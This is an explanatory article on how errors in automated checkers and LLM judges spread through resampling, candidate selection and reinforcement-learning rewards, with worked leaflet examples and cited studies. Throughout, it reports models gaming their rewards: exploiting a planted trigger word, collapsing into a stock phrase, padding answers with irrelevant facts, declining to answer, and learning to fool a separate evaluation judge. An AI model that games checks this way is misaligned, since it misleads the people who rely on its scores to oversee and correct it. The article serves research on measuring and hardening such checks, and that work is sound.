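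Resubmission does less damage if the checker repeats its errors. If it gave every rewording the same verdict, unsupported claims would stay at 6% of the accepted claims. Real checkers probably fall between this case and fully independent verdicts. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models this by giving each faulty item its own chance of acceptance. For example, the checker might always accept 40 of the 200 unsupported claims and accept each of the others one time in 16. It would still accept 50 on the first pass, but after four attempts it would have accepted 76, or 8.7% of the accepted claims.

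The result also changes if the model repairs claims instead of rewording them. Suppose each rewrite repairs half of the unsupported claims and leaves the supported ones intact. With independent errors, the checker then accepts 913 supported and 78 unsupported claims over four attempts. The unsupported share is 7.9%, slightly higher than after one pass, but the hospital gets 153 more supported claims. Each rewrite would have to repair about three quarters of the unsupported claims to match the single-pass share.

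A system could also replace each rejected claim with a new draft. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) models this with a mixture of easy and hard tasks. Suppose the leaflets cover 800 easy points, where 95% of drafts are supported, and 200 hard points, where only 20% are. The first drafts again include 800 supported claims. With up to four drafts per point, about 10% of the accepted claims are unsupported. Most of the extra errors are on the hard points, most of which a single pass would have left blank. More than half of the drafts that pass on the hard points are unsupported.

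*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes drawing new candidates from checking the same answer several times and taking the majority verdict. Like a vote among several checkers, the second procedure makes errors more likely on wrong answers that the checker accepts most of the time. In an example from *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), 40% of the answers are right, and the checker accepts 90% of these whether it runs once or many times. For 60% of the wrong answers, each check has a 75% chance of accepting the answer, and for the rest the chance is 5%. The share of accepted answers that are right falls from 56% with a single check to 50% with a majority over many checks, because the majority accepts all the wrong answers in the first group.

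Picking the highest-scoring of several candidates favours those whose scores are too high. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues measured this with reward models, which score text during training or selection. When they used one reward model to pick a candidate, models with separate pretraining scored that candidate significantly lower. Models that shared the first one's pretraining scored it too high. Larger reward models did not close this gap.

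### How a reward passes on the checker's errors

In reinforcement learning, a model typically writes several answers to a prompt, a checker scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. *DR Tulu* (2025), a research system that cites its sources, uses an LLM judge for part of this score. The judge rates the support for each cited claim as 1 (full), 0.5 (partial) or 0 (none). It also decides whether each uncited claim needs a citation.

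The effect of errors depends heavily on whether the model can learn to cause them. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies, finds that random errors mostly slow learning, while false acceptances that a model can trigger may stop or ruin it. If the checker in the leaflet example makes random errors, a supported claim receives an average reward of 0.95 and an unsupported one 0.25. The difference, Youden's J, is 0.70, so training is slower than with a perfect checker but still favours supported claims.

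Suppose the checker accepts every claim written in a certain style, whether or not the source supports it. A claim in that style gets a reward of 1, which is more than the average supported claim gets, so training makes the style more common. The checker's true negative rate (TNR) on ordinary text may have been high only because the style was rare.

In one arithmetic experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers made a checker accept any answer that contained a particular word. The model trained with this checker had an accuracy of 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when trained with a clean checker. When the word worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it. Weaknesses that nobody planted can have similar effects. With one flawed LLM judge, 94% of a model's outputs became the same stock phrase. Most of this evidence is from mathematics and code, and 44 of the 46 studies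 that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

False rejections can teach a model to avoid claims it should make. One method, KnowRL, includes a reward of +2 for a correct answer, +1 for declining to answer and −1 for a wrong answer. If p is the model's chance of being right, answering pays better than declining when

2p − (1 − p) > 1, so p > 67%

If the checker wrongly rejects 20% of correct answers, a correct answer earns only 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 = 1.4 on average, and answering scores higher than declining only when p is above 83%. If the checker rejects a third of correct answers, answering never scores higher on average than declining, even for a model that is always right. Some of the citation judges described earlier wrongly rejected more than a third of supported claims. Using such a judge to reward citations could similarly teach a model to cite less or to weaken its claims until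 they pass.

Training with NLI checkers has made text shorter and less specific. In the study by Eisenstein and colleagues, summaries became shorter and included fewer numbers with each of five checkers and with their combined score. It isn't clear how much of this came from false rejections, because a summary without numbers also contains fewer real errors.

A judge's instructions can make a reward lenient. The judge's prompt in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) counts a statement as fully supported if "most information" in it is supported. The prompt also asks for nearly identical wording, so the judge may be stricter in practice. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) addresses another loophole by penalizing irrelevant citations, because a model could otherwise cite every document it retrieved.

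### A training reward that rises faster than quality

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by training Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and science questions. A judge rewarded each answer according to a list of criteria, mostly things the answer should contain. The study used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Before training, the weak judge wrongly credited about 10% of all medical criteria and 20% of all science criteria, and the strong judge about 5% of each.

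The reference was a panel of three newer models that came from different companies and were not used in training. Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. They counted a new credit as wrong if all three models rejected it.

| Training judge | Medical: wrong share of new credits | Science: wrong share of new credits |
|---|---|---|
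| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The rise under the weak judge could occur even if the number of new wrong credits stayed the same, because they make up a larger share of all new credits when real progress slows. But the model's score on HealthBench, a separate medical test, also peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong judge, the score was still improving at the end.

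The wrong credits closely resemble false acceptances in support checking. In 36% of them, the answer met only part of a criterion. In 35%, the judge treated something as stated when it was missing or only implied, and in 29%, the judge accepted something related but too imprecise. The task differs from support checking because the model writes the text that serves as evidence, while the criteria stay fixed. Each configuration had only one training run.

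Even with the strong judge, medical training made the model's answers more complete but less factually correct, with correctness falling by 0.85 points on a seven-point scale. The criteria mostly rewarded including information and gave little weight to avoiding errors. When the panel used these criteria, it preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of prompts, but when it judged overall quality without them, it preferred the original model's answers on 78%.

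### Factuality rewards that favour padding or silence

A reward for supported facts can have the same flaw. One method uses a reward that consists mainly of S/(1 + T), where S is the number of supported claims in an answer and T is the total number of claims. An answer with six supported claims out of ten scores 6/11, or 0.55. Even if the checker judges every claim correctly, adding ten well-known facts raises the score to 16/21, or 0.76, while the four unsupported claims remain.

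The method's original paper, *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), tested this. A model trained on the factuality reward alone won only 43.5% of comparisons with the original model. Adding a reward for detail lowered the win rate to 36.9%, as the model added general facts of little relevance. Combining the factuality reward with one for relevance instead raised the win rate to 54.4% and the share of supported claims by 23.1 percentage points.

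*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) reports an attempt to reproduce this method and four others by training the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B, with each one. None substantially improved factuality. After training with one method, FAITH, the model wrote biographies averaging 0.6 claims, compared with 27.6 before the training. With KnowRL, the model's answers became refusals in every run that used the published learning rate or skipped an initial training stage.

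In the reproduction of the padding-prone method, 36% of the biographies contained supported but irrelevant claims, about the lowest share among the methods that gave long answers. Training therefore probably did not cause the padding there. But the run used only a tenth of the original training steps, so it is weak evidence against the original result.

### Weak checkers can still improve a model

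In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) trained a model to summarise BBC news articles, using an NLI checker as the reward and penalising the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. People then judged whether the articles supported 100 sampled summaries from each version. The last column follows from the other two, because the checker must have accepted at least as many unsupported summaries as the difference between them.

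| Training | Checker accepts | People find support | Highest possible TNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.9% | 27.3% | 50% |
| Only examples the checker accepts | 74.5% | 31.3% | 37% |
| Checker as reward, strong penalty | 83.2% | 39.0% | 28% |
| Checker as reward, weak penalty | 94.7% | 56.6% | 12% |

The checker was poor from the start, but using it as a reward doubled the share of supported summaries. People also found the new summaries more concise and better at covering the main points. Filtering the training examples helped much less, and the four-point gain could be due to chance.

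At the same time, the checker became almost useless for finding the remaining errors. Out of every 100 summaries produced after ordinary training, the checker rejected at most 36 unsupported ones and accepted at least 37. After training with the checker as reward and a weak penalty, it rejected at most 5 and accepted at least 38. This training seems to have removed most of the errors the checker could detect and left about as many undetected ones as before. These numbers are approximate because the checker judged the full test set and people judged only a sample.

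Other studies found that imperfect rewards can still improve a model. In one that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of maths questions, and a Qwen model's accuracy rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when no rewards were reversed. But a Llama model collapsed when 30% were reversed. In another study, training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved a model, while training with judges that were 81% accurate or less made it worse.

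Search agents may not learn to cite better if their training doesn't reward citations. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) tested three agents that were rewarded for correct final answers but not for citations. One was also rewarded for steps of the search. None was better than its original model at citing the passage that supported the answer, and one was slightly worse. An imperfect citation reward may therefore be better than none, as long as someone measures its effect independently.

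### When only false rejections cause complaints

Developers can also make a checker more lenient by responding mainly to complaints. Writers notice when a checker rejects a good claim, but people rarely report a false acceptance. Suppose the developers soften the prompt for the leaflet checker until its TPR is 99% and its TNR is 60%. In a single pass over the 1,000 claims, false rejections fall from 40 to 8, so writers have much less to complain about. But false acceptances rise from 50 to 80, and the unsupported share of the accepted claims rises from 6% to 9%.

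This is an argument about incentives, not a measured result, and each complaint may be justified. Amatya and colleagues had two people label 300 claims. Where both labelers agreed, the automatic checker was correct on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected, so loosening a checker like this one might well be sensible.

One-sided correction has also worked when automated. TinyV, which Gupta and Joshi include in their synthesis, uses a small model to recheck only the maths answers that a rule-based program has rejected, so it can only add acceptances. It improved the trained model's accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points, probably because rule-based programs mostly err by rejecting correct answers. But TinyV's false acceptance rate is unknown.

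To keep a checker from becoming more lenient over time, developers can rerun their unsupported anchors after every change to the prompt or threshold. They can also review a random accepted claim for each complaint they investigate.

### Measuring with evidence the model was not trained on

A second checker is useful only if it has no part in training or selection. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a routine in which, every 20 training steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family score the same answers to new kinds of questions. The warning signs are a growing share of criteria that only the training judge accepts and a growing gap between the two judges' scores. In the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, the weak judge's scores never gave a reason to stop training, but the panel's scores peaked midway through.

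However, the second checker may have the same weaknesses as the first. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a model trained with reasoning judges also learned to fool the separate judge used for evaluation. If developers use the second checker to choose which version of the model to release, they also select for its errors, so they need a third checker for the final measurement.

Human labels on accepted text avoid this problem and directly measure how many errors reach readers. In the leaflet example, 200 labels on randomly chosen accepted claims would give an unsupported share of about 15%, plus or minus 5 points, enough to show that the share is no longer 6%. Roit and colleagues found from human labels how far the checker's acceptance rate overstated support.

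Labels on accepted text can't give the true negative rate (TNR), because they leave out the text the checker rejected. To measure the TNR again after training, developers need to label a random sample of all the model's drafts. The sample must be larger if training has made unsupported claims rarer. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* argues that deliberately inserted errors are not a good substitute, because a checker that catches them may still miss the errors this particular model tends to make.

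The TNR can also fall when a developer switches to a more capable model to write the answers. *Variation in Verification* (2025) finds that how easy errors are to detect depends largely on the ability of the model that made them. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a checker's TNR fell from 68% to 17% as the writing model became stronger. That checker had no reference answer, so the TNR might fall less for a checker that has a source. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting both error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training.

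A checker needs to be measured again after it is repaired. In one experiment, researchers retrained judges on weaknesses they had found. Retraining prevented all eight training collapses that false acceptances had caused, but a new search found other weaknesses that fooled the retrained judges up to 31% of the time.
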